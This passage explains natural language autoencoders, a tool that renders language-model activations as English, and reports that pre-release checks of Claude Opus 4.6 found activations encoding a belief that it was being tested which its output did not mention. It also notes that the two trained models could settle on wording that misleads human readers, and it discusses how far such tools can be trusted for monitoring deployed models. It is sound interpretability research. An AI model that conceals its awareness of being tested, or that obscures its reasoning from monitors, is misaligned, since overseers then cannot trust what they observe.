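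One of the partial tools translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. When they used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

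This is very close to what the third view of emergence requires, since the description is far shorter than the activation and is scored on how much of the activation's information it preserves. But training rewards a description for being useful to the second model, not for being true, so the two models could in principle settle on wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
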